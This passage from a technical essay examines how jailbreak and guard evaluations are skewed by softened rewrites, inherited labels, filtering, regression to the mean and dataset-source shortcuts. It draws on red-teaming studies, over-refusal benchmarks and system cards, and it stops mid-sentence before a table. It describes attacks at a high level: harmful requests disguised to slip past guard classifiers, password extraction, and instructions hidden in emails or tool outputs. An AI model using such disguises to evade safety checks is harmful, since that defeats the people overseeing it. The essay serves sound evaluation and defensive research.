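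That is a poor result, because the seeds were half harmful and half harmless, so an attacker that turned every seed into a harmful prompt would score 50%. But the 60% combines harmful seeds that became harmless with harmless seeds that became harmful, and only the first kind would put harmless prompts into a test set built from harmful requests. WildGuard's mistakes also affect the figure. If an attacker disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard classifies it as harmless, the rewrite counts as unfaithful even though it kept the original intent.

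Checking the label also misses drift from one harmful topic to another. Liu and colleagues found that the attacker trained alone kept writing variants of a "disinformation campaign" prompt, even when the seeds were about other topics. Many of those prompts could still be correctly labeled "harmful". But if a tester sorted the results by seed topic, a success rate reported for fraud or weapons might mostly reflect requests for disinformation.

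### Inherited labels

If nobody checks the rewrites, each one keeps the "harmful" label of the original request. In a hypothetical example, a tester gives a generator 100 harmful requests, then sends the resulting prompts to a guard and, separately, to a target model.

| What happened to the request | Number | Guard flags | Target answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator refused | 10 | – | – |
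| The rewrite is harmless | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| The rewrite is still harmful | 60 | 42 | 6 |

With inherited labels, all 90 rewrites count as harmful, and the catch rate is (42 + 3) / 90 = 50%. On the prompts that are actually harmful, the catch rate is 42 / 60 = 70%. The guard correctly let 27 harmless prompts through, but the test counted them as misses.

More generally, let h be the share of rewrites that are still harmful, c the guard's catch rate on those, and f the share of harmless rewrites that it flags. The measured catch rate is then

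hc + (1 − h)f

which is (1 − h)(c − f) lower than the true rate c. In the example, h is 2/3, c is 0.7 and f is 0.1, so the error is 1/3 × 0.6, or 20 points.

The error depends on c − f, so inherited labels lower a guard's score for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose a second guard flags 70% of all prompts, whether or not they are harmful. It catches the same 70% of harmful prompts as the first guard but raises seven times as many false alarms on the harmless rewrites. Its measured catch rate would still be 70%, against 50% for the first guard, so a tester who trusted the labels would choose the worse guard.

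Softened prompts can also distort the ASR. The true rate on harmful prompts is 6 out of 60, or 10%. A judge that only checks whether the target complied would count 6 + 27 = 33 successes out of 90, or 37%, making the target look far less safe than it is. A judge that compared each response with the original request would probably reject the 27 harmless answers but keep all 90 prompts in the denominator, giving 6.7% and making the target look somewhat safer than it is.

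If the pipeline sends the generator's ten refusal messages to the guard as attack prompts, and the guard flags none of them, the measured catch rate falls to 45 out of 100.

Correcting the labels fixes the catch rate for the 60 prompts that stayed harmful, but it cannot recover the other 40 requests. Faithful rewrites of those 40 might all have been caught, or none of them, so the catch rate for the full set of 100 could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. Assuming that the missing 40 resemble the other 60 would be risky, because most of the requests Grok-2 refused were among the most explicit.

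### A better disguise or a milder request?

Developers may take a falling catch rate as a sign that their rewriting method disguises attacks well. But a guard also flags fewer prompts if the requests have become less harmful. Suppose the guard in the example flagged 90% of the original requests and flags 50% of the rewrites. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Rewrites still harmful | Catch rate on harmful rewrites | Flag rate on harmless rewrites | Measured catch rate |
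|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise only | 100% | 50% | – | 50% |
| Disguise and softening | 67% | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| Softening only | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The guard has a serious weakness in the first row, while in the last it catches harmful requests as well as it did before. The measured rate is 50% in every row because it combines how many rewrites are still harmful with how many of those the guard catches. Working out either number requires measuring the other separately.

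Measuring how often the target answers doesn't solve the problem if the judge only checks compliance. The target is more likely to answer a harmful request when it is well disguised, but also when it has been softened into a harmless one. Softened prompts can therefore look like successful attacks on both measures, because the guard flags fewer of them and the target answers more.

*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) proposes a score for rewrites that has the same ambiguity. Similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite counts as evidence that the malicious intent survived. A low estimate from a classifier of how openly harmful the rewrite is counts as evidence of good disguise. A question about how staff can recognise phishing emails could score well on both measures, and so be rated as a good covert attack, because it is harmless and close in topic to a request for a phishing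 email.

A second guard may not help, because a disguise that gets past one classifier may get past another. The tester needs to check the actual request in the rewritten prompt, ideally with people making some of the judgements.

### How often does the intent survive?

Few studies measure this directly, and each covers only part of the problem. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) tests templates that spread a harmful request across several parts of a longer prompt. GPT-4o read each finished prompt and chose which of 22 harmful requests it matched best. GPT-4o chose correctly 86.59% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for random guessing.

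The paper gives the sample size as 20, but 20 answers marked right or wrong cannot average 86.59%. GPT-4o probably judged each of 20 templates with all 22 requests, which would produce 440 answers, and 381 correct ones would give that figure. The result would still rest on only 20 templates.

Choosing from a list works well for finding drift, because a prompt about a different subject should match the wrong request. It works much less well for finding softening. Each of the 22 requests represents a different category of harm, so a question about how to prevent phishing would still match the phishing request best. The 86.59% is therefore a better measure of how many prompts stayed on topic than of how many stayed harmful.

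The rules in *DARWIN* would catch that kind of softening, since they reject any rewrite that turns a request for harmful help into one about prevention. They may also reject some rewrites that are still harmful, because an attack that hides its purpose well can seem ambiguous to GPT-4o, and the rules treat ambiguity as a failure. They might therefore understate how many rewrites stay harmful, while the list-based test would tend to overstate it.

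Measurements of how well machine translation preserves harmful requests are even harder to find, although translation is an established way to build test prompts. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 attack methods, including translation into Zulu. The target may fail to give a harmful answer only because the translation garbled the request, or it may answer a harmless question because the translation dropped the harmful detail. Testers cannot determine how often either happened from success rates alone.

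### When the original label is wrong

If the original request is mislabeled, even a faithful rewrite of it will be mislabeled too. Chu and colleagues compared methods that all started from the same 160 "forbidden" questions, ten for each of 16 categories. They took some questions from earlier datasets and generated others with a specially designed prompt, then screened the generated ones by hand. Two people reviewed every question to confirm that it fit its violation category.

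Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the 160 questions and concluded that answering many of them would not violate any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. For example, one question in the Adult Content category asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. They had become suspicious because the questions often succeeded without any jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates for the plain questions of 31% on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B, with some categories reaching 80% to 94%. These rates could mean that the models were very unsafe or that they were answering acceptable questions.

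Chouldechova and colleagues individually rated only the ten questions on political activities mentioned earlier (one clear violation, seven borderline, two harmless). Most of the ten ask whether the model can do something the policy forbids, without giving the details needed to do it. When given one of the harmless questions, about producing social media posts for a campaign, Llama 3 asked for more information and wrote no posts. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading because so few of the questions clearly ask for anything OpenAI prohibits.

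The seven borderline cases depend heavily on how one reads the policy, which forbids both political campaigning and "facilitating" it. If general advice counts as facilitating and an offer to help counts as a violation, up to eight of the ten labels could be right. On the narrowest reading, only one is. Ten questions from one category are too few to estimate how many of the 160 labels are wrong.

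These results are evidence about the labels and don't show whether a model softened the requests. A generator that softens requests might well produce questions about what a model can do, but a person could just as easily have written them, and the dataset includes questions from both people and models. The two reviewers had approved all ten questions, so human review of the original requests does not guarantee correct labels.

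## How does filtering by a model change a test set?

A filter can remove refusals and softened prompts from a test set, but it also changes the mix of harmful prompts that remain, which can raise or lower the catch rate.

### How a filter moves the catch rate

The formula C = Σ p(x) c(x) combines each prompt's share of the test, p(x), with the guard's chance of flagging it, c(x). Let w(x) be the probability that the filter keeps x. Each prompt then appears in the filtered set in proportion to p(x) w(x). Dividing by the average of w, written E[w], makes the shares add up to 1 again, so the measured catch rate is

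E[wc] / E[w]

The covariance of w and c is E[wc] − E[w] · E[c], and E[c] is the original catch rate C. Substituting gives

measured catch rate = C + Cov(w, c) / E[w]

The rate rises if the filter favours prompts that the guard catches, and falls if it favours those that the guard misses. If the filter discards prompts at random, the covariance is zero, so the rate isn't biased no matter how many prompts the filter discards. The formula also works for the attack success rate (ASR).

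In the earlier invented example, the guard under test catches 98% of blunt requests, 70% of disguised ones and 40% of indirect ones. Suppose the tester filters the human mix with an older guard that flags 95%, 60% and 20%, respectively. The tester could keep the prompts the older guard flags, to make sure they are harmful, or keep the ones it misses, to make the test harder.

| Filter | Blunt | Disguised | Indirect | Measured catch rate |
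|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 30% | 66.6% |
| Keep what the older guard flags | 35% | 55% | 11% | 76.4% |
| Keep what the older guard misses | 2% | 44% | 53% | 54.6% |

The same guard's results differ by 22 points between the two filters, even though the original prompts are the same. The older guard flags 55% of the prompts and misses 45%, and weighting the two filtered results by those shares gives 66.6% again.

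Strict filters can do more damage. If a filter keeps a share k of the prompts, the shift in the catch rate equals

ρ · σ · √((1 − k) / k)

where ρ is the correlation between being kept and being caught, and σ is the standard deviation of c(x). For a guard that catches 66.6% of prompts and always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, σ is about 0.47. With a correlation of only 0.05, a filter that keeps half of the prompts moves the rate by 2.4 points. A filter that keeps one prompt in 80 moves it by 21 points.

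### When the filter and the guard make the same mistakes

The table assumes the two guards' errors are independent within each kind of request. For example, if the older guard misses a disguised request, the guard under test is still 70% likely to catch it. This assumption may not hold if the two guards share training data or a base model.

Cov(w, c) is the sum of the covariance between the averages for each kind of request and the average covariance within the kinds. The table includes only the first part. Suppose instead that the guard under test catches everything the older guard catches, plus some more. Its catch rate is 100% on the prompts the older guard flags and only 26% on those the older guard misses. The average catch rate for each kind of request is unchanged, so a tester who knew only those averages could not predict this result.

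Keeping only the prompts that the older guard misses could also make the test easier. If the guards overlapped as little as their averages allow, the newer guard would catch 61% of the prompts that the older guard flags and 73% of those it misses.

### Agreement that a prompt is harmful

Many pipelines keep a prompt only if one or more models classify it as harmful. This reduces errors from inherited labels. In the previous section's example, the guard flagged 42 of the 60 harmful rewrites and 3 of the 30 harmless ones. A filter with the same flag rates would keep 45 prompts and reduce the harmless share from 33% to 7%.

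The filter would also discard 18 harmful prompts, probably the better-disguised ones. A guard would score higher on the remaining prompts, partly because the labels had improved and partly because the test had become easier. The tester would see only the total increase, not how much of it corrected the catch rate and how much inflated it.

Requiring more models to agree makes the test even easier. Suppose three models screen the human mix, each flagging 95% of blunt requests, 60% of disguised ones and 20% of indirect ones, with independent errors. If a majority must flag a request to keep it in the test set, the measured catch rate is 78%. If all three must flag it, the rate rises to 87%, because almost no indirect requests remain.

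*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of filter to build a set of harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal, which means refusing requests that a model could safely answer. Over-refusal by a target model is equivalent to a false positive from a guard. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote up to 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five prompts meant to look harmful but be harmless. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then decided by majority vote whether each rewrite was safe.

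This filter tends to lower the measured refusal rate on harmless prompts because it removes those that models misclassify as harmful, which a cautious model is also most likely to refuse. Cui and colleagues partly countered this by having a model without safety moderation answer the flagged prompts. A prompt could return to the set if the voting models judged the answer safe.

The choice of voting models also affects which prompts stay in the set. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but left it out because it was too conservative and agreed less with the other judges. If they had kept it, the set would probably have lost more borderline prompts, including some that Claude models refuse.

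To estimate how many toxic prompts got through, Cui and colleagues checked the panel on 100 prompts. It wrongly passed 16% of the toxic prompts and correctly passed 96% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 10% of the rewrites were toxic before screening, about 1.8% of the surviving prompts would be toxic. The published percentages are consistent with the panel passing four of 25 toxic prompts, which is a small sample. Each reference label was a majority vote of five, and the panel had one of those votes. The 1.8% is therefore a rough estimate, and it would be lower if, as Cui and colleagues say, fewer than 10% of the prompts were toxic before screening.

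### Success against another model

Testers who want a harder set often keep the prompts that an earlier or weaker model failed on. The effect depends on which model they use. If a prompt succeeds against a helpful-only model, as Sharma and colleagues required, that mostly shows the prompt still asks for something harmful. Success against a safety-trained model also depends on that model's particular weaknesses, so this filter skews the test set toward prompts that exploit them.

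Cui and colleagues also selected for difficulty this way. From their 80,000 harmless prompts, they made a subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the subset, while an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49% of the full set and 57.4% of the subset. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the subset amplifies refusal rates and say the full set better reflects normal use.

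A change in topics explains about three of the eight extra points. The full set is fairly evenly divided between the ten categories, but prompts about illegal activity and privacy make up a larger share of the subset. If all ten categories had equal weight, the GPT-3.5 rate on the subset would be 54.4%. Harder prompts within each category probably explain most of the remaining increase. The scoring method may also have contributed, since Cui and colleagues scored the full set by looking for refusal keywords but used GPT-4 to score the subset.

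The subset changed the ranking by refusal rate even within one model family. Llama 2 70B refused slightly fewer prompts than the 7B and 13B versions on the full set, but more on the subset (96.0%, compared with 87.4% and 91.0%). Cui and colleagues suspect that their selection method caused this. It used the largest or newest models in each family, so the 70B model's refusals probably helped to choose the prompts.

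Selecting for difficulty can also concentrate labeling errors. If 1.8% of the full set is toxic, it contains more than 1,400 toxic prompts, enough to fill the whole subset. Models should refuse those prompts more often than harmless ones. If three models were ten times as likely to refuse a toxic prompt as a harmless one, about 16% of the subset would be toxic, and the benchmark would count correct refusals of those prompts as mistakes.

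The same thing happens when testers keep only the prompts a guard lets through. In the earlier example, the guard let through 45 of the 90 rewrites, of which 18 were harmful and 27 harmless. A "hard" set made from those 45 prompts would be 60% harmless, up from 33% before filtering.

### Earlier evidence from language-understanding tests

Researchers encountered these problems before they began filtering red-team prompts. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a dataset. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the numerical representations that a chosen model, the "adversary", produces for each text. It removes the examples that enough of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process. Phang and colleagues tried 18 models as the adversary and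 tested all 18 on each resulting set.

In two of the four tasks, MNLI and SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. On both tasks, filtering with strong adversaries left the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, and their ranking changed with the choice of adversary.

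When scores are that close together, a few more correct answers can move a model up several places. Phang and colleagues note that one could read the unstable rankings as a flaw in the filter, or as the natural result of most remaining examples being too hard for any of the models. On the other two tasks, which test common sense, most models still scored well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied with the adversary.

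Filtering hurt models that shared a base model with the filter most. Phang and colleagues filtered a set with one model, then tested a separately fine-tuned version of the same base model on it. That version never rose in the ranking and nearly always fell several places, except for the weakest models, which had little room to fall. Sharing a base model was therefore enough to produce shared errors.

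Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same effect when people wrote the examples. In the ANLI dataset, writers tried to produce examples that a particular model would get wrong. RoBERTa-Large was that model in the second and third rounds, and it scored markedly below chance on the examples from those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. Few such datasets exist, so the researchers draw only tentative conclusions here.

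The filtered sets also contained more examples with disputed labels. Five people had labeled each MNLI and SNLI example, and they had agreed less on the examples that survived stronger adversaries. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving examples were difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabeled. They suggest that combining several adversaries might reduce the disadvantage to any one model, but expect disputed labels to remain a problem.

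None of these tasks measured safety, and the models were much smaller than today's. But the formula applies to any score that averages over examples, and people can disagree about what is harmful at least as easily as about whether one sentence follows from another.

### Choosing prompts on a few successes

A model's answers can vary between runs, so an attack may succeed once by luck. If a tester keeps the attacks that succeeded and runs them again, some will fail. The attack success rate (ASR) will then drop even if the target hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

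Suppose 1,000 prompts include 900 weak ones that each succeed 5% of the time and 100 strong ones that each succeed 50% of the time. The tester tries each prompt once and can expect 45 weak prompts and 50 strong ones to succeed. All 95 have a perfect record. When the tester runs them again on the same target, the expected ASR is only

(45 × 5% + 50 × 50%) / 95 = 28.7%

A prompt's chance of surviving the filter is now its chance of success, q, so the covariance formula gives an ASR of E[q] + Var(q) / E[q] on a new run. In the example, this ASR is higher than the 9.5% for the original 1,000 prompts but far below the 100% recorded during selection.

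Requiring more successes helps only partly. If the tester keeps only prompts that succeed three times out of three, nearly all the remaining prompts will be strong, but their expected ASR on a new run is still only about 50%. A developer who compared a new model's 50% with the old model's 100% would report a large improvement even if the two models were identical. Keeping only an attacker's strongest attacks, as in some tests with GPT-Red, creates the same risk. People who check only the responses that a judge has marked as successes also see a selected sample.

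*AdversaBench* (June 2026) shows that a success rate means little when prompts are kept only if they succeed. The target is Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper describes as deliberately weak. All 45 seeds led to a confirmed failure within the five-round limit, which the paper calls "by design".

The number of rounds reveals more. Seeds about reasoning or tool use needed 1.1 rounds on average, while those about following instructions needed 2.4. Only 40% of the instruction seeds succeeded in the first round, compared with 90% in the other two categories. (These percentages appear to describe the ten original seeds in each category, without the 15 that the project added later.)

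Repeated attempts give the judges more chances to make a mistake. As a hypothetical example, if a panel wrongly confirmed a failure in 5% of correct responses and the target always answered correctly, 23% of seeds would still have a "confirmed" failure after five rounds. Any pipeline that stops at the first confirmed failure will include some of its judges' errors in the test set.

*AdversaBench* tested 15 of its prompts on another model, Llama 3.3 70B. It reports, from a preliminary manual review, that a "substantial fraction" also worked there, but gives no number. Llama 3.3 70B had also been the main generator and one of the three judges, so the test is weak evidence of how well the prompts would work on an unrelated model.

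### Plausibility, topics and duplicates

Some filters don't test whether a prompt is harmful or successful. A plausibility filter, for example, removes prompts that don't read like a real user's, often because they are garbled or encoded. The filter's effect depends on the guard.

Suppose 10% of the candidate prompts are encoded. Guard A treats strange text as suspicious, so it catches 95% of the encoded prompts and 65% of the rest. Guard B can't read the encoding, so it catches only 20% of the encoded prompts, but it catches 70% of the rest. Before filtering, A leads by 68% to 65%. If the filter removes all the encoded prompts, B leads by 70% to 65%. Whether the filtered set is a better test depends on how often real attackers send encoded text, which can't be learned from a filter that judges how natural a prompt looks.

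A topic filter keeps only some categories of harm, which can change the results a lot when a model behaves very differently between categories. On the harder OR-Bench subset, Claude 3 Opus refused 39% of the harmless prompts about sexual topics but at least 90% in each of the other nine categories. A tester who removed the sexual prompts would make Opus look more prone to over-refusal. If the developer publishes a rate for each category, readers can easily correct for a change in the mix by applying their own weights, but they can't correct for a category that the filter removed entirely, because no results for it remain.

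Removing duplicates makes repeated prompts count less. Suppose a set of 1,000 prompts contains 400 copies of one well-known attack, which the guard catches, and 600 different prompts, of which it catches 60%. The catch rate is 76% with the copies and 60% without them. If the copies exist only because a generator collapsed onto one pattern, the lower figure is probably more useful. But if many real attackers copy the same published jailbreak, 76% may be closer to the guard's catch rate in use.

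Filters that remove near-duplicates also need a rule for how similar two prompts can be. If a filter compares embeddings, it may treat a harmful question and a similarly worded harmless one as duplicates, and which one it keeps can depend on the order in which it reads them.

Most pipelines use several filters in a row, and their effects on a guard's score can offset each other. Suppose a tester keeps only the prompts from the human mix that one model flags as harmful and a second model misses. Both models flag 95%, 60% and 20% of the three kinds of prompt, and their errors are independent. The guard's measured catch rate is then 63%, close to the original 66.6%. But the filters have removed 82% of the prompts, and disguised requests now make up 68% of the set instead of 50%. A different guard could score very differently on this set than on the original.

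### Test sets that developers build to be difficult

Developers have a practical reason to select difficult prompts. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said its recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so the set could no longer be used to detect small changes in safety. OpenAI therefore introduced a harder set drawn from real user conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the harder set concentrates on cases that earlier models had not handled well, and that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the harassment prompts, so about 18% of its responses broke the rules. By contrast, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would break the harassment policy in a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic.

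The first figure is more than 300 times the second, partly because of selection for difficulty. Both are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.056% is a share of all conversation turns, most of which presumably have nothing to do with harassment.

The same system card gives an example of disputed labels in a difficult set. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which do not violate its policies.

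A test set built from old failures can also miss new ones. The filter removes every prompt that the old model handled well, so the new model's behavior on those prompts can't affect the score. Suppose the old model reliably fails on 1% of prompts, and the new model fixes half of those failures but fails on 1% of the prompts that the old model handled well. The failure rate falls from 100% to 50% on the filtered set, but rises from 1% to about 1.5% across all prompts.

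OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results that could fit this pattern. On the difficult prompts about sexual content, the score rose slightly, from 0.944 for GPT-5.5 to 0.948 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI replayed a broad sample of ordinary conversations with each model, it predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, a 40% increase. The evidence for this increase is modest because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, did not correct for testing several categories at once, and made the forecasts before release.

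In a broader comparison, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) examines 13 cases in which the real rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between OpenAI models. Scores on the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about as well as chance. Replaying representative conversations predicted it in 12. Thirteen cases from closely related models are a small sample, and the team was evaluating its own method. Still, the difficult prompts came from real conversations, so unrealistic wording is unlikely to explain their poor predictions, and the way they were selected is a more likely cause.

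Selection also complicates comparisons between a new model and its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that GPT-Red and other attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused more of them than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI says the older models' lower refusal rates are expected because the prompts targeted earlier models. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from the choice of prompts.

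Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps check whether Astra learned to resist only the attackers it trained against. The older models could still have been that attacker's targets, so this does not make the comparison with them even. A fairer comparison would also include attacks developed against Astra. OpenAI separately ran attackers that adapt to each model's answers over several turns, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

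Testers still need difficult test sets to find rare failures. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Testers looking for such failures have to choose prompts likely to cause them, so the failure rate on those prompts does not measure how often the failures occur in ordinary use.

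## How far do measured rates move when the source of the prompts changes?

When the source of the prompts changes, a guard's score can move by about one percentage point or by more than 60. The studies behind these figures also changed other things, such as the topic, format or kind of attack, so none of them isolates the effect of who wrote the prompts.

### Testing a guard on a dataset it has never seen

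Developers usually train and test a guard on prompts from the same datasets. They keep the test prompts out of training, but the training data still contains thousands of similar ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* measures how much this inflates the results. It pools 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. The guard is a probe that uses a language model's activations to score each prompt.

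The study tests the probe in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation splits the pooled prompts into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

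The main measure is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC is 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rises from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Probes on three other models also got worse. The AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma 3 27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 on two small Qwen3.5 models. The study reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9.

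Some of the fall may come from how the study combines its results. Each held-out dataset has its own probe, and the overall AUC is computed across all the probes, whose scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold for flagging a prompt ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another.

Accuracy on individual datasets avoids the problem of comparing scores across probes, though it still depends on the threshold. Six datasets have official test sets, so the study could compare accuracy with and without the dataset in training:

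| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy with dataset in training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Every Mosscap prompt is an attack, so accuracy on Mosscap is the share of attacks caught, which falls by 20 points. The Enron emails are all harmless, and the false positive rate on them rises from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so small differences between the columns are weak evidence of a real change.

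The change varies with the dataset and the underlying model, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but when the study held each one out, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the held-out catch rate was 98.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0% for the smallest Qwen model.

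### How a guard can learn the source instead of the harm

The study has 17 datasets after merging a small password dataset into the much larger Mosscap. Six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A classifier that could recognise only which dataset a prompt came from, and gave each prompt the majority label of its dataset, would be right for about 90% of the 105,000 prompts. It would have no basis for labelling prompts from a new dataset.

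Real probes also have access to information about which dataset a prompt came from. The study trained a second classifier to identify the dataset using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations, which the main probe uses.

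Every Mosscap prompt includes the same system instruction to protect a secret password, so a probe could learn to flag that instruction regardless of what the attacker wrote. Emails may cause a similar problem. When Enron is left out of training, much of the remaining email data comes from two collections of attacks, which may explain why the probe then raises so many false alarms on ordinary emails.

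This shortcut can't explain every drop in accuracy. Half of the Jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset doesn't help predict the label, yet accuracy still fell by 25 points. The probe may have learned patterns that separate malicious from harmless prompts only within that dataset. For example, if a model wrote a dataset's attacks and people wrote its harmless prompts, the probe could separate them by writing style alone.

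To look for shortcuts, the study compares the weight w_j that a probe gives to feature j with the weight w_j^(−i) it gives after dataset i leaves the training data. It then takes the lowest ratio:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

An r_j near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. The study calls a feature a shortcut if its r_j is below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama 3.1 8B met that definition. The count is 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

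A low ratio is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a feature that truly detects password extraction would also lose weight if the only dataset about password extraction were removed. Removing all 14 suspected shortcuts changed the average AUC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The study therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

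The study tried removing information about the source more aggressively by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. The probe's accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. Information about the source and information about harm therefore seem to overlap. The best of the seven fixes the study tried raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

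Much of the gap may arise because removing a dataset can also remove a kind of attack. When the study held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, leaving the probe with no dataset of plain harmful requests, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Even a guard that used no shortcuts could lose accuracy when such examples are missing.

The datasets also differ in language, layout and topic, and the study does not sort them by whether people or models wrote them. The gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points therefore shows how much an unfamiliar source can matter for a guard of this kind, but replacing human prompts with model-written ones could have a larger or smaller effect.

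Finished guards can also do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on prompts from published datasets and 33.8% on 145 new prompts written for the study. Of the ten guards, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points. The paper suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks. But the new prompts set their requests in a professional context, while the published ones were openly harmful, so the new set was probably harder even for a guard that had not overfitted.

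*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a detector from the company ProtectAI, which had an F1 score of 1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0 on the unseen JBB-Behaviors set. (F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, and is 0 when a detector catches nothing.) *GuardNet* interprets this as evidence of memorisation, but the detector may have failed because its developers built it for a different task. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that the detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests, and JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests.

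### When all the harmful training examples are synthetic

Developers who lack real attacks can create a source shortcut by accident. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small guards for two financial applications at JPMorgan. One guard had to detect prompt injections, and the other had to detect off-topic questions. The team had plenty of harmless user queries but few examples of what the guards should block, so they had a language model write those examples.

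A second model, the discriminator, received one real and one synthetic query and had to identify the synthetic one. A third model then used the discriminator's explanations to revise the generator's instructions so that the next batch would be harder to tell from real queries.

The training data for the injection guard contained 500 harmless queries from real users and 500 unsafe synthetic ones. The off-topic guard's data contained 250 of each. The examples to block were therefore exactly the synthetic ones, so a guard could have fitted this data perfectly by learning to recognise machine-written text.

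When Lakara and colleagues let the discriminator's instructions change during training, the instructions moved towards this shortcut. The original version was to identify the real query "based ONLY on the language patterns", but after one revision the instructions described real data as safe and synthetic data as harmful. The team therefore kept the discriminator's instructions fixed and revised only the generator's.

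The validation sets had the same split between real and synthetic queries, so they could not have shown whether a guard relied on the shortcut. The final test sets could, at least in part, because they contained only real queries labeled by people. The injection guard correctly classified 95% of 581 queries, of which 467 were safe and 114 unsafe. Even if all its errors were missed attacks, it would still have caught more than 70% of the unsafe queries, so it had clearly learned more than how to spot synthetic text.

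The off-topic guard's result is less reassuring because it was right on 76% of 154 acceptable and 46 off-topic queries, while a guard that allowed everything would have scored 77%. Judging from the published scores, it caught about 22 of the off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 acceptable ones. Some of these errors could be due to a source shortcut or to the difficulty of deciding what is on topic. Testing the guard on harmless synthetic queries would help distinguish these explanations, because a guard that relied on the shortcut would flag many of them.

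### Human and synthetic prompts on the same guards

*NodeSyn* comes closer to a direct comparison of human and synthetic prompts. It covers two topics, self-harm and medical advice, and uses three guards that it calls A, B and C. The human-written prompts come from existing datasets. A model wrote the generic synthetic set from a short instruction to produce test queries. For the structured synthetic set, a fine-tuned model divided each topic into three levels of subtopic, another model searched for relevant user groups and countries, and a final prompt combined these details into queries.

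The table gives the share of prompts that each guard passed as safe:

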